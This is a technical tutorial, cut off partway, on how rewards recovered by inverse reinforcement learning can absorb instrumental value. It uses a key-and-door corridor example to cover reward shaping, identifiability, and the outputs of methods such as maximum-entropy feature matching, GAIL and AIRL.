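# Instrumental value in rewards recovered by inverse reinforcement learning

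## Rewards, values and what inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) wants from a record of what it does. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step the agent takes. People can use it to predict the agent, to study it, or to train another agent that pursues the same things. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to merge into a congested freeway. From recordings of earlier drivers on entry ramps, an IRL method can estimate how a typical driver weighs speed against safety, so engineers don't have to guess the weights.

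People want some things for their own sake and others only for what they lead to, and both kinds of wanting affect what they do. A driver who stops at a petrol station wants a full tank only in order to finish the journey. An IRL method applied to this behaviour may nevertheless return a reward that values a full tank for its own sake. The value placed on the full tank is an example of leaked instrumental value, the part of a recovered reward that is assigned to a state or action only because of what it leads to.

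### States, actions and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning builds on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A state describes the agent's situation completely enough that knowing more about the past would not help predict what comes next. In each state the agent picks an action. The dynamics determine which state follows from each state and action, sometimes with an element of chance. The reward is the number the agent receives for that step. A policy assigns an action to every state, or a probability to each action available in that state.

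The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise the expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward of the first step. Arora and Doshi list three forms of reward, which depend on the current state alone (a state-only reward), on the state and the action, or on the state, the action and the next state.

An agent in a corridor starts at A and can reach a goal, G, in two ways. It can fetch a key, which brings it to state K, open a door, which brings it to D, and step through to G. Or it can walk round through W1, W2 and W3 to G. Every state except G also offers the action "wait", which leaves the agent where it is. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering G and 0 for every other step, and nothing further happens at G. The discount factor, γ, is 0.9, and every action always succeeds.

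### Value, Q-value and advantage

The value V(s) of a state is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from s onwards under the best policy. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and follows the best policy after that. Two equations tie them together:

Q(s,a) = reward for taking a in s + γ × expected value of the next state

V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) among the actions available in s

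Substituting the first into the second gives the Bellman equation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods for solving it. They explain that it has exactly one solution when γ is below 1 because each round of substitution shrinks the distance between any two guesses at V by at least a factor of γ, so every starting guess converges to the same answer. Anyone who knows the reward, the dynamics and γ can therefore compute the values and find the best action in each state, which is the one with the largest Q-value.

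The advantage A(s,a) is Q(s,a) minus V(s). It measures how much worse an action is than the best one available, so it is zero for the best action and negative for the rest.

We can calculate the values in the corridor by working backwards from the goal. At D the agent can enter G in one step and collect a reward of 1, so V(D) = 1. K is one step further away, and that step gives no reward, so V(K) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A is another step away, so V(A) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Walking the long way round from A takes four steps instead of the key route's three, so its value is discounted once more, to 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Waiting once at A and then fetching the key also takes four steps and has the same value.

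| State | V | Action | Next state | Reward | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | fetch the key | K | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| A | 0.81 | walk round | W1 | 0 | 0.729 | −0.081 |
| A | 0.81 | wait | A | 0 | 0.729 | −0.081 |
| K | 0.9 | forward (open the door) | D | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| K | 0.9 | wait | K | 0 | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| D | 1 | forward (enter the goal) | G | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | wait | D | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

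The states on the long way round follow the same pattern, with values of 0.81 at W1, 0.9 at W2 and 1 at W3. Every row in the table has a positive Q-value, although only one has a nonzero reward.

### Ends and means

Philosophers have long distinguished what is good for its own sake from what is good for the sake of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for their needs to be satisfied, which may be good because it brings them pleasure. If each thing is good because of the next, the chain must end at something good for its own sake, which explains the goodness of everything before it.

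We can ask the same questions about the corridor. The agent fetches the key in order to open the door, and opens the door in order to reach G. The questions stop at G, because the reward function assigns G a reward of 1 without any further reason. The parallel is only structural, since the encyclopedia entry is about what is good, often in a moral sense, while a reward function represents what a particular agent wants, which may be trivial or bad.

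Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, apply the distinction to reinforcement learning. Reward expresses terminal goals, the things an agent wants as ends. Value also reflects instrumental goals, the things it wants as means, because a state that gives no reward still has a high value if it leads to later reward. The state in which the agent holds the key, for example, has no reward and a value of 0.9, all of it instrumental. Most states have some reward of their own. Their value is that reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and only the second part is instrumental.

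In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may prefer vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she likes them, the assistant should cook them more often. If she would rather have ice cream, it should look for a healthier kind. Her choice is the same in both cases, and an assistant that settles on the wrong explanation will keep serving her food she dislikes.

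Marklund and colleagues also give a definition for one clean form of the error. A recovered reward conflates reward and value if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

for some β greater than 0 and at most 1. They call β the degree of conflation. At β = 1 nothing is left but the value function, and a reward of that kind pays the agent for being well placed. (Their value function measures rewards against the long-run average where the corridor uses a discount, but the idea is the same.) They concede that the definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of this kind. Leaked instrumental value is the wider notion: a reward that pays for the key and for no other means contains it, whether or not any β fits.

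### The inverse problem

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, posed the reverse problem in 1998. According to Arora and Doshi, he was thinking of computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to write by hand. He also argued that a reward transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does. If the corridor's door is welded shut, an agent following a copied policy will still fetch the key, even though it no longer helps, while an agent that knows the reward can plan another route. The argument depends on recovering the right reward, though. If the recovered reward also gives a high value to holding the key, the agent may keep fetching it after the door is welded shut.

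Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formalised the question as finding the reward from the states, actions and dynamics of an MDP and the behaviour of an agent that acts optimally in it. They described the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms. Two of them assume that the observer knows the whole policy. One of these finds a reward for each state in a finite set, and the other fits the reward as a weighted sum of features when the set of states may be infinite. The third algorithm works from a finite set of observed trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

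The main obstacle Ng and Russell found, which they called degeneracy, is that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. The crudest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal. They proposed heuristics that choose, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. This rules out the zero reward, but it does not favour ends over means. In the corridor it can favour means over ends, because an extra reward for fetching the key widens the gap in value between fetching and the other two actions at A.

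More data of the same kind would not be enough to identify the reward, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit this observation to Russell's 1998 paper. A reward is identifiable when the data and assumptions determine it up to a stated kind of change. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set aside changes of scale and potential-based shaping, which adds to the reward without ever changing which policy is best. They point out that other differences between rewards do alter the best policy, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

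Economists had been working on nearly the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car ownership in Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely changed it much. Past data could not show how people would respond to a lower tax, so the economists estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict what would happen under others. Because those preferences had to still apply after the rules changed, it makes a practical difference whether people want a thing for itself or because the present rules make it useful. IRL has also been used on a large scale in engineering. Rawat and Rust report that a team working with Google Maps data fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

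*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the data as a fixed log of states, actions and next states, with no rewards. The observer usually has to supply the dynamics, and always some idea of how the agent chooses. The observer also has to supply a discount or planning horizon, and a wrong guess there can lead to wrong conclusions about what the agent wants.

### How the demonstrator chooses

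The observed agent is called the demonstrator or, in much of the literature, the expert. The oldest assumption, which Ng and Russell made, is that the demonstrator is fully optimal and always takes an action with the highest Q-value. In the corridor, such an agent always fetches the key, opens the door and enters the goal. The observer learns which action has an advantage of zero in A, K and D, but can't learn the size of the other advantages, because an agent that would lose 0.081 by waiting behaves exactly like one that would lose 8.1.

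Rawat and Rust note that an MDP generally has a single best action in each state, so an optimal agent should never vary its choice in the same state, yet almost all recorded behaviour varies. Economists usually explain this by assuming that the agent has private reasons the observer cannot see. They model these reasons as a random bonus attached to each action on each occasion, and the agent picks the best action given those bonuses. IRL researchers more often assume that the agent receives a bonus for entropy, meaning for spreading its choices across actions. Gleave and Toyer explain that this model is appealing because it can treat a poor action as a random mistake, so no demonstration is impossible under it.

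Kang shows that the two accounts lead to the same equations, provided the private bonuses are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution, with mean zero and unit scale) and the entropy bonus has weight 1. The resulting agent is the soft-optimal demonstrator, who chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

probability of a in s = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s,a)) over all actions

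Here Q and V are "soft" versions that count future entropy bonuses along with future rewards, so they differ from the numbers in the table by an amount that depends on the size of the reward. With a reward of 1 at the goal, the bonus for varied behaviour outweighs the reward for arriving, and a soft-optimal agent at D enters G on about 22 percent of its steps and waits on the others. With a reward of 50, the agent behaves almost optimally, fetching the key on about 97 percent of its decisions at A and walking or waiting on a little under 2 percent each.

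Taking logarithms in the formula gives Q(s,a) − V(s), the soft advantage, so an observer who sees enough choices can use these small percentages to measure how much worse the agent considers walking or waiting to be. An optimal demonstrator would never have revealed this. But advantages are calculated from Q-values, which already add the reward for a step to the discounted value of what follows. For fetching the key, the table gives 0 for the reward and 0.81 for what follows, and the agent acts on the sum. The observer still has to work out from the agent's choices that the key is worth nothing in itself.

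## Work out which rewards explain the same demonstrations

An observer who sees only the agent's choices in the corridor can explain them with a reward for entering G. A reward that gives part of that amount for picking up the key and the rest for entering G explains them equally well. The range of rewards that fit depends on the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the observer can choose one number freely for each state, and has a good deal more freedom if the demonstrator never makes a mistake.

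### Payments that leave the best policy alone

The central result about such rewards comes from research on reward shaping, in which engineers training an agent add smaller rewards on the way to a distant goal. Without them, the agent may wander for a long time before it reaches the goal by chance. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) trace the idea to Skinner's 1938 work on guiding animals from simple to complex behaviour, and the mathematics to a 1975 paper by Porteus.

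Carelessly chosen rewards can produce unintended behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected some reward on each lap without any penalty.

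Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, closed this loophole. Their method starts from a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state, and adds

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward of each step from s to s'. The agent earns something when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Their theorem is that this addition never changes which policies are best.

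In the corridor, let K and D have a potential of 0.5 and every other state a potential of 0. With γ at 0.9, the rewards along the key route become:

- fetching the key: 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45
- opening the door: 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05
- entering the goal: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5

Nearly half of the reward for reaching the goal has moved to the key. The key is still useless in itself, so the 0.45 is leaked instrumental value. Yet the discounted total of the route from A is 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.81, the same as before.

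To prove the theorem, we add up the extra payments along any trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one by the time at which it arrives:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels its counterpart in the third, and so on. Mathematicians call a sum that collapses like this a telescoping sum. After N steps only two terms are left:

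γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as N grows. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on its start and end points. The argument doesn't rely on the dynamics, so it holds in every environment.

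The same argument works from any starting state. Shaping lowers V(s) and every Q(s,a) by Φ(s), so the advantages do not change. At K, for example, the value drops from 0.9 to 0.4, but waiting is still 0.09 worse than opening the door. Klassen adds that shaping lowers the value of every policy at s by the same Φ(s), so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

Engineers who use shaping deliberately put instrumental value into the reward. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the value function, because it would make every state's remaining value zero and learning easy. In one experiment from the 1999 paper, the agent has to collect numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal. The potential rises with each flag, so the agent is rewarded for collecting flags even though they are only a means to reaching the goal.

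The theorem holds whether or not the potential is sensible. Müller and Kudenko (2026) rely on this in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They use a small AI model to label which of two images is closer to the goal, and they train a potential on the labels. The labels are often wrong, but a bad potential can only reduce the gain in learning speed and does not change which policy is best. An observer trying to infer the reward from the best policy therefore cannot tell which potential the reward includes.

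### Why terminal states need a potential of zero

The proof relied on γᴺΦ(s_N) going to zero as the trajectory gets longer. If the episode stops at s_N, that term stays in the sum, and the agent's actions affect it because they determine where and when the episode stops.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a starting state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second. The agent prefers the unrewarded state whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1.

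Even with only one terminal state, shaping can change the optimal policy if the agent can put off reaching that state. Suppose G has a potential of −2 and all other states have 0. Entering G then gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and waiting at D gives 0, so the agent waits forever.

If the agent stayed at G and the shaping continued, every further step from G to G would give a shaping reward of (γ − 1)Φ(G). These rewards would add up to −Φ(G) and cancel the leftover term, but ending the episode removes them. Setting Φ(G) to zero solves the problem because the missing rewards would then be zero. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but this fails because the same misleading difference in potential can occur one step earlier. The zero-potential rule also covers recordings or training runs that stop after a fixed number of steps. The last state of such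 a run must be assigned zero potential in that run, although it can keep its ordinary potential in runs that continue past it.

Adding a constant to a reward runs into the same problem. In a process that never ends, adding 0.2 to every step doesn't change which policies are optimal, because it equals shaping with a potential of −2 in every state. But in the corridor, where the episode ends at G, the agent at D would get 1.2 for entering G and 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 for waiting forever, so it would do better to wait. Anyone comparing two recovered rewards "up to a constant" should first check whether the agent can choose when the episode ends.

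### What the converse requires

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added term not of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) changes the best policy in some environment. Their proof allows for every possible dynamics, as *Reward Shaping* notes, so it applies to someone who knows nothing about which states can follow which.

Jenner and colleagues showed that a weaker requirement is enough. They start from a list of possible transitions, which in a grid of rooms might exclude diagonal jumps. They then require "distinguishing actions", meaning that whenever two different states can follow s, one action can lead to the first and a different action can lead to the second. Under this condition, shaping is still the only addition that preserves the best policies for every reward and for all dynamics compatible with the list.

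Suppose the agent can choose between two routes from s, and an added term adds more in total along the first than along the second. Under some reward, the second route is better by less than that difference, so the added term reverses the agent's choice. A harmless term must therefore add the same total along every route from s. If we call this total −Φ(s), it must equal the amount added at the first step plus γ times −Φ(s'), so the amount added at the first step is γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The condition on actions is needed because any added term would be harmless if every state offered only one action.

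The converse concerns additions that are safe in a whole family of environments and for every underlying reward. Demonstrations usually come from one environment and one reward, so the converse doesn't show that shaping covers every reward that fits them. How much the reward can vary and still fit the demonstrations depends on whether the demonstrator's choices reveal the size of the advantages.

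### All the rewards that fit a soft-optimal demonstrator

Suppose the observer has watched a soft-optimal demonstrator long enough to know π(a|s), the probability of each action in each state, and also knows the dynamics and γ. The rewards that fit are then exactly those of the form

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

where v is any function that assigns a number to each state, and E[v(s')] is the average of v over the states that may follow. Each choice of v gives one reward, and v turns out to be that reward's (soft) value function. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved it for agents that receive an entropy bonus.

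One half of the proof shows that every reward that fits has the form given by the formula. For any such reward, log π(a|s) equals the soft advantage Q(s,a) − V(s), and Q(s,a) equals r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]. Substituting for Q(s,a) and solving for r(s,a) gives the formula, where v is the reward's own value function V.

For the other half, we pick any v, define r by the formula and check that r produces the observed behaviour. If v is the value function, then Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s')], which equals log π(a|s) + v(s). The soft value of s is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s,a)) over all actions. That sum equals exp(v(s)) because the probabilities π(a|s) add up to 1, so the soft value of s is v(s), as we assumed. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so v is the value function, and the agent's probabilities exp(Q(s,a) − v(s)) are the observed ones.

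We can try the formula at D, with a reward of 50 for entering the goal. The soft-optimal agent enters on 99.3 percent of its steps and waits on the rest. The logarithms of the two probabilities are about −0.007 and −5.001. Since G is terminal, v(G) is 0.

| Observer's choice of v(D) | Reward for entering G | Reward for waiting at D |
|---|---|---|
| 50.007 | 50 | 0 |
| 25.007 | 25 | −2.5 |
| 0 | −0.007 | −5.001 |

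The first row is the true reward. The second is the earlier shaped reward, multiplied by 50. The third is the logarithm of the agent's own probabilities. All three rewards predict exactly the same choice probabilities at D, so no statistical test on those choices can distinguish between them.

Subtracting the formula for one v from the formula for another shows that any two rewards that fit the demonstrations differ by potential-based shaping, averaged over next states. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) explain the intuition in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Raising the reward in the current period and lowering it in the next does not change the best policy in the long run. Leaked instrumental value often takes this form, with reward added at the key and subtracted at the goal.

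Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns. With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined. In the corridor, A has three actions and the five other states before G have two each, so the reward consists of 13 numbers. The policy gives 7. The other 6 are the values of A, K, D, W1, W2 and W3, which the observer can choose freely.

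The formula fixes the scale of the reward only because it assumes that the entropy bonus has weight 1. Cao and colleagues write it with a general weight λ in front of log π(a|s) and assume that the observer knows λ. An observer who guesses twice the true weight will recover rewards twice as large, and they will still fit the demonstrations perfectly.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones, including continuous positions and speeds. They study tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the potential has to be zero after the last step, for the same reason as at G. In their result, the reward can also take any value in situations that occur with probability zero, such as states that the agent can never reach from where it starts.

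An observer can narrow the choice of v by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, by knowing the reward of one action in each state, or by watching the demonstrator under different dynamics or a different discount factor.

### The extra freedom when the demonstrator never errs

When the demonstrator is fully optimal, the rewards that fit have almost the same form as before:

r(s,a) = A(s,a) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

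The observer can again choose v freely. The advantage A(s,a) must be zero for the action the demonstrator takes, but the observer can choose any negative value for every other action. In the soft-optimal case, log π(a|s) determined these values. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, extending the 1999 theorem beyond shaping.

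This extra room allows rewards for a means that are not subtracted later. Suppose the recovered reward adds a small bonus c to the true reward for every step that ends in K or D, where the agent is holding the key. At D the agent can enter the goal for 1, or stay and collect c forever, which is worth c / (1 − 0.9) = 10c. Entering is still an optimal choice as long as c is at most 0.1. The same limit applies at K. At A the bonus only makes fetching the key more attractive. So any bonus of up to 0.1 per step fits the behaviour of an optimal demonstrator.

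| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward | Reward with key payment of 0.09 | Advantage, true or shaped | Advantage with key payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fetch the key | 0 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| A, walk round | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.081 | −0.252 |
| A, wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.081 | −0.098 |
| K, open the door | 0 | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| K, wait | 0 | −0.05 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.009 |
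| D, enter the goal | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D, wait | 0 | −0.05 | 0.09 | −0.1 | −0.01 |

The last two columns have zeros in the same places, so all three rewards have the same best actions. But the key payment changes the other advantages. Waiting at D has an advantage of −0.1 under the true reward and −0.01 with the key payment.

A soft-optimal demonstrator would reveal this difference. If we multiply all rewards by 50, so that the goal gives a reward of 50 and the key gives 4.5 per step, such an agent waits at D on about 56 percent of its steps, compared with less than 1 percent under the true reward. The comparison works only if the observer has the right model of how the demonstrator makes mistakes.

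Since the reward for holding the key is not a form of shaping, the converse implies that some change of environment will make it lead to the wrong behaviour, and a small change is enough. Suppose the passage behind the door is two steps longer, and the agent leaves the key in the lock when it goes through. The goal is now three steps from D, so reaching it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, while holding the key forever is worth 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. An agent that optimises the recovered reward therefore picks up the key, keeps it and never reaches the goal. (With only one extra step, the two options would tie at 0.9.) Under the true reward, the best choice from A is to walk round, which is worth 0.729, because the key route is now worth only about 0.656.

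### Which ambiguities matter for which purpose

Each of the changes to the reward described so far can be detected from some kinds of data but not others. Skalse and colleagues use this to classify ambiguities by asking which transformations of the reward would leave each source of data unchanged. One source is at least as informative as another if every transformation that leaves the first unchanged also leaves the second unchanged. By this measure, the choice probabilities of a soft-optimal demonstrator are more informative than a record of its best actions alone. When two sources are combined, the only transformations that remain undetectable are those that change neither source, which is why earlier researchers found less ambiguity when they combined behaviour from several tasks.

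Letting the reward depend on the next state creates another ambiguity. Suppose fetching the key succeeds half of the time. A reward of 0.9 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 0.45 for either outcome. The agent chooses its action before it knows the outcome, so only the average affects its choice. Cao and colleagues therefore treat this dependence as adding nothing in a fixed environment, and replace such rewards with their averages.

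Whether an ambiguity is tolerable depends on how the observer will use the reward. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes between using IRL to copy a demonstrator's behaviour and using it to learn what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. Copying only requires recovered preferences that help reproduce the behaviour, even if they are not the real ones, whereas learning the demonstrator's aims requires preferences that are as faithful as possible. The corridor's shaped reward is good enough for copying the agent in the unchanged corridor, but it gives a wrong account of how the agent values the key.

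Prediction in a new environment falls between these two purposes. A reward can misrepresent what the demonstrator wants for its own sake and still give correct predictions, but only if the error doesn't affect the predicted behavior under the new dynamics.

### When shaping survives new dynamics

The shaping theorem holds under all dynamics, but a shaped reward is safe to reuse in every environment only if the shaping term is recomputed from the state the agent actually reaches. Many methods instead store one number for each state and action. The formula in *Reward Shaping* for rewards of this kind shows that the added term then contains the transition probabilities of the environment in which it was calculated. The stored number stays the same when the environment changes.

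Suppose the key came from a cupboard at A, and someone has emptied the cupboard. The action "fetch the key" now leaves the agent at A. If the reward function recomputes the shaping term, the reward for fetching is 0.9 × Φ(A) − Φ(A), which is 0 because Φ(A) = 0. The agent therefore has no reason to fetch and walks round to the goal.

If the reward was stored as r(s,a), fetching still earns 0.45, because it led to K in the old corridor. There, a deduction at the goal offset this reward, but now the agent can keep fetching without ever incurring the deduction. Fetching forever is worth 0.45 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.5, while walking round to the goal is worth only 0.729. The agent therefore reaches into the empty cupboard forever and earns a true reward of zero. The same would happen with any stored reward above 0.0729 per fetch.

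The same stored reward still works after a different change. Suppose the cupboard is full but the door is welded shut, so that trying to open it leaves the agent at K. The stored reward for opening the door is −0.05. Recomputing it for a step from K to K gives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5, which is also −0.05, because K and D have the same potential. An agent that fetches the key receives 0.45 and then loses 0.05 at every later step. The discounted total of these losses is 0.45, so fetching the key is worth zero and the agent correctly walks round.

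In general, a stored shaping term is harmless in a new environment if it is also a shaping term there. That means there must be some potential Ψ, which may differ from the old Φ, such that

stored term for s and a = γE[Ψ(s')] − Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with the average taken under the new dynamics and with Ψ equal to zero at terminal states. If the agent is soft-optimal, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, because two rewards produce the same soft-optimal behaviour only when they differ by shaping under the dynamics in force. A fully optimal agent may tolerate small violations, as it would tolerate a stored payment of 0.05 for reaching into the empty cupboard.

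When the cupboard is empty, no potential can satisfy the condition. Fetching and waiting both lead from A back to A, so a shaping term would have to be the same for both, but the stored terms are 0.45 for fetching and 0 for waiting. Looking for pairs of actions that have the same start and end states but different stored terms is a quick way to find this problem before reusing a reward.

Storing the reward as r(s,a,s') helps only if the method has learned the right numbers for steps that did not occur in the demonstrations. In the recordings from the original corridor, the agent never stayed at A after reaching for the key. The demonstrations therefore don't constrain the reward for that step, and the number the method returns comes from the method's assumptions.

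## Find out whether your method returns a reward, a Q-value or an advantage

IRL methods differ in the kind of number they assign to a step. In the corridor, waiting at D has a reward of 0, a Q-value of 0.9 and an advantage of −0.1. Entering G has a reward of 1, a Q-value of 1 and an advantage of 0. All three functions rank entering above waiting, so you can't tell them apart by checking only which action scores higher. The difference appears when an agent adds up the numbers over time, as agents do with rewards.

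### What happens when an agent adds the numbers up

Suppose an engineer gives the corridor's Q-values to a new agent as rewards. At D, entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Waiting gives 0.9 and leaves the agent at D, free to wait again. Waiting forever is therefore worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9, compared with 1 for entering G. So the agent fetches the key, opens the door and stays in the doorway forever. From A, this plan is worth 8.91, while the demonstrator's route is worth 2.43.

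The error is double counting. Waiting at D has a Q-value of 0.9 because an agent that waits once and then enters G receives the reward of 1 one step late. The 0.9 already includes the reward for entering. If an agent collects the 0.9 as a reward and then waits again, it has been rewarded for an entry it has not made, and every further wait rewards it for the same entry again.

Q-values do reproduce the demonstrations if the agent acts on them greedily, taking the action with the largest Q-value at each step and not summing the values over time. (To imitate a soft-optimal demonstrator, it instead samples actions with probability proportional to exp(Q).) But an agent that uses Q-values this way is copying a policy, so it will keep fetching the key after someone has welded the door shut.

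Advantages are safer to add up. The demonstrator's actions all have an advantage of 0 and the others have negative ones, so waiting at D forever is worth −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1 and entering is worth 0. The reason is that the advantage is a shaped reward:

A(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s)

The advantage is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with the value function as the potential. Using it as the reward therefore doesn't change the best policy, as long as the environment stays the same.

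Using the advantage as a reward is an extreme case of shaping, because entering G now earns no more than fetching the key. With the door welded shut, the milder shaped reward, which has a potential of 0.5 at K and D, still sends the agent the right way, but the stored advantages do not. Under them, fetching the key and pushing at the welded door forever earns 0, while walking round earns −0.081 at the first step, so the agent keeps pushing.

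### What each method converges to

Maximum-entropy feature matching describes each step by features, such as "enters G" or "picks up the key", and gives each feature a weight. The reward is the weighted sum of the features. The method computes the soft-optimal policy for the current weights, counts how often each feature occurs under that policy and compares the counts with those in the demonstrations. It then raises the weights of features that occur more often in the demonstrations than under the policy, and lowers the weights of those that occur less often. The weights stop changing when the counts agree. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) shows that this update follows from maximum likelihood, because the gradient of the log-likelihood is the difference between the two sets of counts.

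The method returns a reward, in the sense that it plans with the result in every round. That reward may still contain future value. Shaping adds the same discounted total to every trajectory from a given start, so it doesn't change the likelihood, and the gradient never moves the weights in that direction. The features and the starting weights therefore determine which of the rewards that fit the data the method returns.

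In the corridor, suppose the goal has a reward of 50, the demonstrator is soft-optimal, and every action in every state has its own weight, starting at zero. With exact gradients and discounted counts, the method converges to the reward with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the demonstrations. That reward gives about 1.1 for fetching the key, 1.4 for opening the door and 1.7 for entering G, and between -3.7 and -4.8 for waiting in A, K or D. The true reward has one large weight, and many small weights can fit the same behavior with a smaller sum of squares. If "enters G" is the only feature, the same procedure returns 50 for the goal and zero for the key.

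Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two networks against each other. One is a policy, the learner. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability D(s,a) that a step came from the demonstrations and not from the learner. The learner receives a higher reward for steps that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. For a given learner, the best possible discriminator is

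D(s,a) = p_E(s,a) / (p_E(s,a) + p_π(s,a))

where p_E and p_π are the frequencies with which the demonstrator and the learner produce the step. When the learner has matched the demonstrator, the two frequencies are equal and D is 0.5 everywhere. Fu and colleagues conclude that it is unsuitable as a reward.

A common choice for the learner's reward is −log(1 − D), which at this point equals 0.69 for every step. A new agent trained on this reward in the corridor would wait forever, since waiting is worth 6.9 and entering G is worth 0.69. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, describe a further practical problem, which is that neural networks tend to lose what they learned earlier as they train on new data. By the end, the discriminator has trained for a long time on learners that are nearly as good as the demonstrator, and it may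 no longer give a random policy low scores. An untrained agent can then receive misleading rewards from its first step. Luo and colleagues address this by combining discriminators from different stages of training.

Fu and colleagues' own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), gives the discriminator a particular form:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

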